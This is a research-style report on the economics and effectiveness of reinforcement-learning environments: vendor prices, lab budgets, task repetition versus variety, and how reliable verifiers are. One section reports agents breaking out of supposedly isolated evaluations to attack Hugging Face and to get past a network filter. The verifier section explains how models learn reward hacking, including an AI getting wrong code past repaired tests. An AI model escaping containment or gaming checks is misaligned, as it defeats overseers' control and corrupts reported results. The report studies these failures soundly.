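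In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Early in 2026, roughly halfway through that year, the usual range was $200 to $2,000, and one founder thought $20,000 possible but rare. The forecast was therefore too high for an ordinary task, unless prices rose sharply in the following months. It looks more accurate for the most demanding work. A $1,000 task in a rich application costs $2,500 once the buyer has paid for the application, and a non-exclusive task at $1,000 would cost $4,000 to $5,000 with exclusive rights. The interviewees did not say which kind of sale their usual range referred to, so the comparison with the forecast is uncertain.

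### Spending set against compute

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the abstract of a later talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the investor Zhan claims that leading laboratories are budgeting "billions" for environments, but names no laboratory or source.

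Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research and development compute for 2026, which is roughly double the 2025 amount. The ratio is about 5%, but it compares Anthropic's spending on environments with OpenAI's spending on compute. If Anthropic's research compute budget were half of OpenAI's, $1 billion would be 11% of it. If half of that budget went to reinforcement learning, environments would cost about a fifth as much as reinforcement learning compute. Greenblatt expected a tenth, so his guess could be too low for Anthropic, even though compute remains by far the bigger expense.

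Vendors' revenues give a rough check on what laboratories spend. Mercor's are the best documented, because The Information obtained a financial document that gives them. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises the document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from developers of AI models. The company pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be around $410 million for the half-year. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. CNA (2026) reports that it raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

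Most of this money covers more than environments. Mercor's main business is supplying lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers who judge models' answers and produce training data. On 9 July it announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments, so the first-half figures predate the deal. The industry is shifting towards reinforcement learning, though. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That work can include writing rubrics and grading answers as well as building environments.

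Spending on even the broad category is small next to spending on compute. Mercor's $2 billion a year, the roughly $1 billion that Kourabi and Patel believed Surge was earning, and perhaps $300 million for AfterQuery add up to about $3.3 billion, which is about a sixth of the research compute spending projected for OpenAI alone. The total leaves out smaller vendors and everything laboratories build themselves, but price alone is still unlikely to stop a leading laboratory from buying more. If laboratories can't get enough good tasks, the more likely obstacle is the time and management needed to make them.

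### Why laboratories use vendors, and why some stop

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that established data firms charge partly for their quality checks, but mostly for staffing a project faster than a laboratory could hire. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a new company's first customer, and probably wants enough competition to push prices down. They believe OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, separate research teams do much of the buying.

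Laboratories that bring the work in-house avoid the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities secret. In some fields, above all AI research, they already employ the experts. Mercor's accounts show a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so a laboratory that hired the same people directly could save at most $330 on a $1,000 task, before paying its own managers to find and supervise them. OpenAI is building a human data team and already has its own platform for contractors, Feather. xAI has hired tutors directly since it began.

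Secrecy may matter more to laboratories than the margin. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, when it sold to all the main laboratories. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several other laboratories largely stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting. Meta suspended work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. The Information doubts that environment start-ups have any lasting protection from competitors. Mercor expects foundation model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

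Companies that own popular software don't need to copy it. They have the real application, know its odd cases and can see how customers use it. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. The terms are private, but Barber and Denain think such partners often help create environments or tasks. Google is unusual in owning Docs, Sheets and Gmail as well as a leading model. Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to be a bigger obstacle than technology if Google tries to train on what users do in these applications.

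Other owners would rather keep AI agents out. Amazon has blocked most of them from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. Google has tightened the limits on automated copying of products such as Gmail, which makes it harder for outsiders to build replicas. Environments based on this kind of software are scarce partly because the owners refuse access, which a laboratory can't fix by hiring more task writers.

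### Sales to Chinese laboratories

US vendors also sell to Chinese laboratories. Forbes reported that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. EconoTimes traces the estimate to two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also notes that the estimate covers data services in general; the amount spent on environments is unknown.

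In November 2026, ChinaTalk named nine vendors with ties to Chinese laboratories. Its evidence varied by company and doesn't establish that all nine sold environments. The best-supported case is Mercor, which sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, according to data ChinaTalk saw. Kourabi and Patel had earlier written that they believed Surge supplied Moonshot and Z.ai, and that environments played a huge part in improving those companies' Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 models. They offer no experiment that separates the effect of the environments from that of the rest of the training.

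Vendors differ widely in how much they depend on Chinese buyers. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) cites Forbes' figures, which put sales to China at about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue and at least $50 million of AfterQuery's recurring revenue. Mercor's 2% must be less than $13 million, since its revenue for the whole half-year was $614 million. The $50 million was half of AfterQuery's reported $100 million a year, but that total dates from April. AfterQuery's co-founder said revenue had reached several times that amount by July, so the Chinese share may have fallen well below half. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

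Resale complicates the idea that environments are scarce. Like other software, a finished environment costs almost nothing to copy. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* describes ready-made datasets that vendors sell to many customers at high margins. Vendors can therefore charge less for a non-exclusive copy than they spent building the original. If a task costs $1,500 to make and sells for $500, the vendor breaks even on the third sale. The exclusivity premium fits this pattern, because a vendor that gives up four or five possible sales will want four or five times the price.

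Copying environments gives each buyer more tasks but creates no new ones, so leading laboratories can still face a shortage. A task that a leading model now solves every time may still suit a weaker model, so a vendor can resell it to a laboratory further behind. ChinaTalk describes vendors hurrying to do this because an environment loses value as models improve. The cheap copies are therefore mostly of tasks that will soon be too easy for the strongest models, and laboratories training those models still have to pay somebody to build new ones.

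ChinaTalk reports that some Chinese buyers purchase exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, which spares them from testing poor ones. Testing takes a lot of computing power because each trial requires many rollouts. If buyers seek out products because a competitor has already tested them, reliable information about which environments work is also scarce. An exclusive contract only partly protects that information, because the vendor's staff can avoid the same mistakes when they build something similar for another customer.

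Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the US government could stop the sales under existing law. So far its controls have focused on hardware. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, divides the November 2026 export rule into three parts: chip smuggling, rented computing power, and chips that Chinese companies have made abroad. None covers training data. A ban would cut Chinese laboratories off from the American products, but Chinese investors are already trying to set up cheaper domestic suppliers.

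### When containment was the limit

For part of 2026, some laboratories chose not to use environments and computing power they had. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant for deployment of its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

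OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). It isn't clear whether the paused training has restarted.

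During these pauses, containment was the limiting factor, so buying another thousand environments of the affected kind, or more chips to run them on, would not have improved the models. Anthropic paused only its higher-risk environments, a narrower restriction than OpenAI's in September, which covered nearly everything that makes an environment more than a question and an answer. Better isolation would remove this limit, but it makes environments harder to build, because the more closely an environment resembles a real company's network, the more ways out the builder has to find and close before a capable model starts to train in it.

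## Whether more and more varied tasks make models more capable

Laboratories pay for new tasks because they expect them to produce better models. They need fewer new tasks if a model can practise the same problems many times without worse results, but they have to keep buying if new abilities come only from new kinds of task. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on open models far smaller than those that leading laboratories train.

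### Repeating the same problems

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. In one experiment they fixed the total amount of practice and varied the repetition, so that some runs went through a large set of problems a few times and others went through a small subset, with the same mix of easy and hard problems, many times. For example, if the total were 50,000 problems, counting repeats, using each one 25 times would leave only 2,000 distinct problems.

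Tan and colleagues found that repeating training problems up to 25 times didn't significantly raise the share of wrong answers on held-out problems, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted. They conclude that the total amount of practice matters more than the number of distinct problems. This is probably because the model generates new attempts each time it is given a problem, so it isn't trained on the same text repeatedly.

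Training on each task more times could shrink the estimated shortage of tasks a good deal. Barnett and colleagues calculated that a very large training run would need about 5,700 years of task-time before rounding, assuming about 1.6 passes through the data, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero. With 25 passes and everything else unchanged, the run would need about 365 years. The published stocks of tasks added up to about 166 years, so the gap would shrink from 34-fold to roughly twofold. That is a best case, because some tasks would expire before the 25th pass.

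Reuse also strengthens Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks. Under its assumptions for 2026, each use of a task costs $480 in compute, so 25 uses cost $12,000. A task that teaches 5% more is therefore worth about $600 more.

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at the data company Snorkel AI, tried much smaller sets. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 100, 200 or 500 computer-generated problems of a single type: counting numbers that meet certain conditions, finding structures in graphs, or tracking pieces on a grid. "Easy" sets held problems that at least two-thirds of ten other models had solved. "Mixed" sets drew about equally on easy, medium and hard problems. The table shows percent accuracy on a mixed test.

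| Type of problem | Training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting | Mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs | Easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs | Mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid | Easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid | Mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On counting tasks, training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty improved the model as much as training on 500 easy ones. Mixed difficulty didn't have this advantage on graph tasks, where the model often ran out of tokens on the harder problems before giving a readable answer.

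More problems sometimes made the result worse, as in the row for mixed counting problems. But within each type of problem, every run had the same number of training steps, so each problem in a set of 500 got a fifth as much practice as one in a set of 100. The model's validation score in counting was still rising when training stopped. The drop probably reflects too little compute for the larger set, and a longer run might have reversed it. Differences of a few points in this table also mean little, because Bauer and colleagues ran each setting only once, and one run collapsed partway through and ended below the untrained model.

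### One example, and what the model already knew

In 2025, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. The model reached the same score when it was trained on about 1,200 problems instead.

One problem can't teach the algebra, geometry and probability in that test. Most of that knowledge must already have been in the model, and the training made the model use it more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues made this objection more broadly the same year. They found that, with many attempts per problem, models solved at least as many problems before reinforcement learning as after it. The small model that Xiong and colleagues tested solved about three times as many problems with many attempts as with one, which shows how much ability a single attempt can miss.

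A few examples may therefore be enough to make a model reliable at something it can already do sometimes, but this is weak evidence about how many tasks it needs to learn something it can't do at all. The same doubt applies to Tan and colleagues' 25 repetitions, because Qwen2.5 was also trained on a lot of mathematics before reinforcement learning began.

### Adding kinds of problem

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of task variety directly. They wrote 400 environments by hand, each a small program that generates as many problems as needed and checks the answers. The tasks include sorting a list, completing a Sudoku and finding a route that visits every point of a network. The model has to work out the answer without running code, while the checker can run it. In many cases checking is also easier than solving. To set an integration problem, for instance, the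 program picks a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original.

Each environment has its own difficulty scale, such as the length of the list to be sorted. Training starts at the lowest level. Once the model solves at least 90% of the hardest current problems, the program moves up a level, and it eventually drops the easiest problems. With a fixed range of easy sorting problems, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning. With a very wide range, most problems were too easy or too hard. Environments that adjust their difficulty stay useful for training longer than ordinary tasks, at least where a harder version requires more skill.

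To test the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments and built training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 from the rest, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, on each set under identical conditions. All four models were consistently more accurate on the 50 unseen environments when trained on larger sets. Even a single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a lack of problems can't explain why the small sets did worse.

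The 50 unseen environments come from the same builders and the same kinds of source, such as programming contests, as the training environments. A set of 256 is more likely than a set of 4 to include one that closely resembles any given test environment, so this resemblance may explain part of the gain. For a harder test on outside benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues trained on all 400 environments, starting from the same stalled Nvidia model that *BroRL* and *Golden Goose* had improved by other means. In about 1,100 GPU-hours, the model's average over six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continued training on its 136,000 old problems had added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The new environments differed from the old problems in subject and had adjustable difficulty, so the larger gain can't be attributed to variety alone.

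Zeng and colleagues also compared their environments with DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, by training another small model on each for the same number of steps. Training on the environments gave scores about two points higher on average, with roughly equal results on AIME. DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build, and they call their own approach far more cost-efficient. At $100 an hour, $138,000 would pay for about three and a half hours of work on each of 400 environments, so the cost comparison depends heavily on how long each environment took to write.

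In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write environments. They gave the model about 100 topics, asked for eight environments on each, and kept the 418 that passed their filters. Training on problems from these environments raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%.

They then held the total at about 16,000 problems and varied the number of environments the problems came from. The third column of the table applies the overlap formula from the discussion of task counts, assuming that any two problems from the same environment overlap by 10% in what they teach.

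| Environments | Problems from each | Worth in independent tasks | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 65.9% |
| 25 | 640 | about 250 | 71.2% |
| 100 | 160 | about 950 | 69.9% |
| 400 | 40 | about 3,300 | 75.2% |

Models trained on the largest number of environments clearly did best. But training on 100 environments gave slightly worse results than training on 25, and 25 were enough for more than half of the total gain. The table reports one run per setting, so it supports the claim that variety helps but doesn't show how fast the benefit grows.

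BIG-Bench Hard also favours this method, because He, Weir and colleagues collected topics by showing a language model one problem from each of the benchmark's tasks. The environments therefore lean towards the skills the benchmark measures, and 400 of them cover more of those skills than 25 can. Part of the gain is again ability that the untrained model already had but did not show. With three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model scored 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%, which cuts the advantage from 9.3 points to 2.8.

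The same study also trained a model with rewards based on answers that Claude had reasoned out itself, without code to compute or check them. That model reached 68.8%, a loss of 6.4 points, which is about as large as the loss from cutting the number of environments from 400 to 100.

### What each environment contains

In July 2026, *Echoverse*, by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, argued that automated systems can produce environments in bulk, so the bottleneck is now what each one contains. Their team at Microsoft Research built working imitations of ten kinds of application, including email, online banking and a lodging marketplace, plus two collections for practising a single type of control.

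They call an environment deep if a user can complete every workflow its tasks require and each workflow leaves a change in the database that a verifier can check. A booking site with many pages is still shallow if nobody can set the number of guests. Depth therefore depends on the tasks, so a deep environment can leave out any feature that no task uses.

Most of the experiments use imitation rather than reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, the verifier filtered out failed attempts, and a Qwen model with 9 billion weights was trained to imitate 21,009 of the successful ones. Its average success rate across 14 test sets rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4.

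To isolate the effect of depth, Pandya and colleagues built a shallow and a deep environment for each of two real websites. Tasks in the shallow environments were short and self-contained, while in the deep ones early actions changed what the model could do later. They trained one model on each type and tested both on the live sites.

| Live site | Before training | After shallow environments | After deep environments |
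|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

The deep environments did better on both sites, but each site had only a few dozen test tasks. A five-point difference is about two tasks, and the 17 points on Hugging Face are about six tasks of 37. The two sets of training data were also similar in size but not matched. Pandya and colleagues treat the result as a sign that shallow training can be worse than none, and don't use it to estimate the value of depth.

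In the experiment on single controls, practising one control surprisingly helped the model with another almost as much as practising that other control directly. One collection varies date pickers and the other varies search filters. The model's success on unfamiliar date pickers rose from 34.0% to 54.0% after it practised only date pickers, and to 50.7% after it practised only filters. On unfamiliar filters, filter practice added 21 points and date-picker practice added 19. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from something the two collections share, such as operating an unfamiliar interface or stopping at the right point. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but it weakens the case for building a collection around each control a model fails on.

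Repairs had large effects too. In the lodging environment, a faulty control for the number of guests had made many bookings impossible. Fixing it raised the share of affected bookings that a user could complete from 48% to 78%. In the team-chat environment, the verifier no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of gradable tasks from 34% to 99%. A laboratory that only counted its environments would have missed these faults. After two rounds of repairs to the lodging environment, a model trained on it succeeded 38.5% of the time, up from 16.2%, but the tasks had also changed, so the two scores don't come from the same test.

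The number of environments matters as well as their quality. When Pandya and colleagues added environments, success on WebVoyager, a test on live websites, kept improving and was highest with the full set. The average score on their own tests also rose, though partly because each added environment gave the model practice for one of those tests. When they instead raised the number of training examples from 6,400 to 20,000 with the same environments, success on WebVoyager barely changed (54.8% to 55.6%), and on Online-Mind2Web, a similar test, it fell from 40.1% to 37.2%.

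In one further run, they used reinforcement learning on 353 tasks from five of the environments. After about two passes through the tasks, the average score on 125 held-out tasks from the same environments had risen from 58.8% to 68.0%. This shows that the environments work for reinforcement learning, but the run varied neither depth nor number, so it doesn't show that depth matters more than number with this kind of training.

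### Transfer to unseen kinds of task

How many kinds of task a lab needs depends on how much training on one kind improves a model's performance on others. The next table lists the tests in which models were tested on different kinds of task from those they were trained on.

| Source | Trained on | Tested on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Mathematics | Programming and science | Almost none |
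| Tan and colleagues | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Worse for some larger models |
| Zeng and colleagues | 400 puzzle environments | Six reasoning benchmarks | Up 3.37 points |
| He, Weir and colleagues | AI-written puzzle environments | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.3% to 91.4% |
| He, Weir and colleagues | AI-written puzzle environments | AIME 2024 | 9.8% to 14.0% |
| Pandya and colleagues | Date pickers | Unfamiliar search filters | 62.8% to 82.1% |
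| Pandya and colleagues | Imitation applications | WebVoyager | 66.5% to 71.5% |
| Pandya and colleagues | Imitation applications | Online-Mind2Web | 40.5% to 43.4% |

(The last two rows use a browser service that gets past blocks on automated visitors, so their figures are higher than those above.)

Training on puzzles improved the models' mathematics, but training on mathematics didn't improve their puzzle-solving. One explanation is that hundreds of different puzzles may teach habits that a single subject doesn't, such as checking intermediate results. Another is that Qwen models already know plenty of mathematics and benefit from any training that makes them work more carefully. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The AIME gain is also small in absolute terms, at a little over one problem out of 30.

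Practitioners' reports fit the more cautious rows of the table. Some say that training on mathematics transfers poorly to other work, and Scale AI sees some generalisation, with limits. Even in the most realistic test, gains shrank steeply outside the training environments: the Microsoft model gained 31 points on imitation applications but only 5 and 3 on live websites. Pandya and colleagues had expected a modest effect because the live tests mostly involve looking things up on public pages, while their environments train work behind a login. When they added an imitation code-hosting site to an earlier training mix, success on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, so training for a particular site helps.

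Barnett and colleagues hope that training on thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. The evidence so far shows some transfer, but only between similar tasks, such as from one puzzle to another or from one web form to another. Answering Dwarkesh Patel's objection would require showing that a model trained on many environments learns an unfamiliar job faster, and none of these studies tests that.

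### Cheap repetition, valuable variety

The findings on repetition and variety come from different tests, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues repeated mathematics problems and tested on more problems from the same collection, while Zeng and colleagues added environments and tested on other environments. A couple of thousand problems may represent contest mathematics well enough that more would add little, without helping a model with unrelated tasks such as booking a flat. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* fits this explanation, since new repositories and apps helped there, while new random seeds barely did.

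A laboratory short of tasks in a field it already covers can therefore repeat them, at least for a while, but repetition doesn't make up for having no tasks in other fields. This makes the shortage look smaller when measured in task-time but largely unchanged when measured in kinds of work. It is also a reason to buy a few hundred tasks in each of many applications rather than many thousands in one, although someone has to build or buy each new application before anyone can write tasks for it.

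### From small models to frontier training

The experiments on variety and on what environments contain all trained models with 9 billion weights or fewer. Tan and colleagues went up to 72 billion, and their results on model size offer some guidance about larger models. They describe the share of wrong answers $L$ after a model with $N$ weights has trained on an amount of data $D$ as

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N},$$

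where $E(N)$ sets the starting level and $k(N)$ measures how quickly errors fall. Using models of up to 32 billion weights, they estimated $K_{\max}$ at 0.163 and $N_0$ at 17 billion for the versions without instruction training, and this predicted the 72-billion model's progress well. Ten times as much data removes about 10% of the errors of a model with 7 billion weights, and about 26% for one with 72 billion. The same form of equation fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. So larger models get more out of the same tasks, although the advantage levels off as $N$ grows.

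Other differences also make it risky to apply these numbers to frontier models. A frontier model has already practised many kinds of task, and going from 16 kinds to 256 may help far more than going from 10,000 to 20,000. Its earlier training has probably also brought out much of the hidden ability that a little training brings out in a small model. That would make results from training on a few examples less relevant to it, and new kinds of task more relevant. The Microsoft model also learned by copying a stronger model, which a frontier laboratory can't do.

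The figure of 25 repetitions is the one most likely to mislead, because it comes from mathematics problems with short answers. A coding task involves a particular bug in a particular repository, and a large model that trains on it 25 times may start to memorize the fix. If memorization began after five repetitions, the very large run would need about 1,800 years of task-time, or 11 times the published stocks, instead of 365 years.

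## Why reliable verifiers are hard to build

A lab can use one copied website for hundreds of tasks, and an expert can write a prompt in minutes. The verifier is harder to get right because it has to score every attempt a model might make, including ones its builder never thought of. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". If few builders can meet this requirement, good verifiers will be scarce even when applications and prompts are plentiful.

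### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier can accept bad work or reject good work. Accepting bad work distorts rewards most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks that it truly solves 2% of the time, and the verifier wrongly accepts 2% of the failures. The verifier rewards the 200 successes and 196 of the 9,800 failures, so about half of all rewards go to failed attempts.

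Let $p$ be the share of attempts that truly succeed, $a$ the share of failures that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of successes that it rejects. The share of rewards that are false is

$$F = \frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p) + (1-b)\,p}.$$

The table assumes that the verifier never rejects good work.

| True success rate | Accepts 0.5% of failures | Accepts 2% | Accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% false | 49% | 83% |
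| 10% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |

A verifier that works well for tasks of medium difficulty can therefore work very poorly for hard ones, which are the tasks laboratories most want to buy. Rejecting good work increases the share of rewards that are false, because it removes true ones. If the verifier in the example also rejected half of the successes, two-thirds of the rewards would be false.

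False acceptances can also make an impossible task look solvable. With this verifier, such a task would still show a pass rate of 2%, close to the minimum that many builders look for.

### Random errors and learnable ones

Training can still go well when half the rewards are false. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to cause them. If errors are random, a failure earns an average reward of $a$ and a success earns $1-b$. The gap between them is

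$$J = 1 - a - b,$$

which is 0.98 in the example, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. The false rewards go to 196 unrelated failures, so their effects largely cancel out over many steps, while the true rewards keep reinforcing what works. Dividing by the standard deviation, as basic GRPO does, weakens the signal further, to about 70% of its error-free strength in large groups.

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

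Suppose instead that 2% of failed attempts share some feature, and the verifier accepts exactly those failures. The overall error rate is the same, but an attempt with the feature always earns a reward, while other attempts rarely do. Training makes the feature more common, which produces more false rewards and makes the feature more common still. Reward hacking can begin this way without the model planning it, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

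*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding errors to a verifier for sums of decimal numbers. Moderate random errors mostly just slowed learning. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly just slowed it, because the models learned to use another format. But when the verifier was changed to accept answers that were merely close, within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the rollouts no longer differed in reward and learning stalled.

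Gupta and Joshi also made the verifier accept any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The first word came with mostly sound reasoning, while the second brought in a way of answering that ruined the arithmetic. Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so a low error rate measured before training is poor protection.

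Real tests don't always cause this kind of damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on the same 250 tasks with either the original test suite, which had about three tests per task, or a larger one with about 105. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original suite, but the resulting models scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks. An audit of 2,821 programs that passed the original suite but failed the larger one found that about half were actually wrong. The share of rewards that went to programs the larger suite would fail was at its long-run level from the first training steps.

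Zhang suggests that training favored mistakes the models already made and had not taught them to exploit the tests. Those models had 1 to 1.5 billion weights and trained for 400 steps on short programs. A stronger model in a longer run would have more chance to find a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. The result is therefore weaker evidence that frontier laboratories can use flawed tests safely than that some of those tests are harmless.

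False rejections waste compute but are easier to repair. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the two error rates separately and adjust the training update for them. They also use an appeals process to estimate how often the first verifier rejects good answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this approach added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Nobody had tested the correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

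### What each kind of verifier can score

The more open-ended the work, the more a verifier has to rely on judgment.

| Verifier | What it can score | Common errors | Main cost of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Mathematics, factual questions | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Hard questions with known answers |
| Unit tests | Code with specified behaviour | Miss untested faults or reject valid designs | Tests for each task |
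| Reference program | Rebuilt software | Misses differences on untried inputs | A thorough set of inputs |
| Final-state check | Bookings, spreadsheets, databases | Misses harmful side effects or rejects other good outcomes | A working application and a rule for each task |
| Rubric scored by a model | Reports, medical advice, design | Accepts work that only looks good | Expert time for the rubric, and a model call per attempt |
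| Learned reward model | Style, helpfulness, human preferences | Its scores drift away from real quality during training | Human comparisons to learn from |

Even rule-based checkers, the simplest kind of verifier, make mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, they almost never accept a wrong mathematical answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. Software settings also affect accuracy. Across four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers, the share of answers accepted ranged from 54% to 95%, even though every answer had the same value as the reference and was only written differently.

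Formal proof checkers shift the difficulty from checking the proof to stating the problem correctly. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author intended.

Models used as verifiers can score more kinds of work but are less reliable. In one test on MATH-500, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If those rates held on tasks where 2% of answers were correct, about 95% of rewards would go to wrong answers. One learned reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so a developer can't predict from the kind of verifier alone which error will be more common.

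These differences help explain why reinforcement learning started with mathematics. One answer checker can grade answers to a hundred thousand questions, so the work of perfecting it is spread across all of them. Most tests and rubrics fit only one task, and each new one can introduce different errors.

### Audits of carefully built tasks

Software benchmarks give some idea of how often even carefully built tests are flawed. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation,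 and in 18.8% they checked for features that the prompt never mentioned.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. If none of the others has a flaw, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI calls the benchmark's error rate relatively low, which may be fair for the set as a whole. But the audit looked only at problems that models often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good work and to miss tests that accept bad work.

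The audit's result also matters for choosing training tasks. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a task look hard, so a laboratory looking for hard tasks will select a disproportionate number of broken ones. Filtering by pass rate removes tasks that no attempt passes, but it may keep a flawed task if an occasional attempt happens to match the implementation its tests require. Training would then reward the model for guessing that implementation.

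OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI wrote in *SWE-Bench Pro* that people had verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

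*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers then repaired or retired 480 tasks in 404 engineer-hours. That is about 50 minutes per task, or $84 at $100 an hour, which is cheap compared with usual task prices. But when Rajan had an AI model attack 100 tasks from the repaired version, it got incorrect work past the tests on 23. A first round of repairs may cheaply remove the obvious faults but leave many that only a determined search would find.

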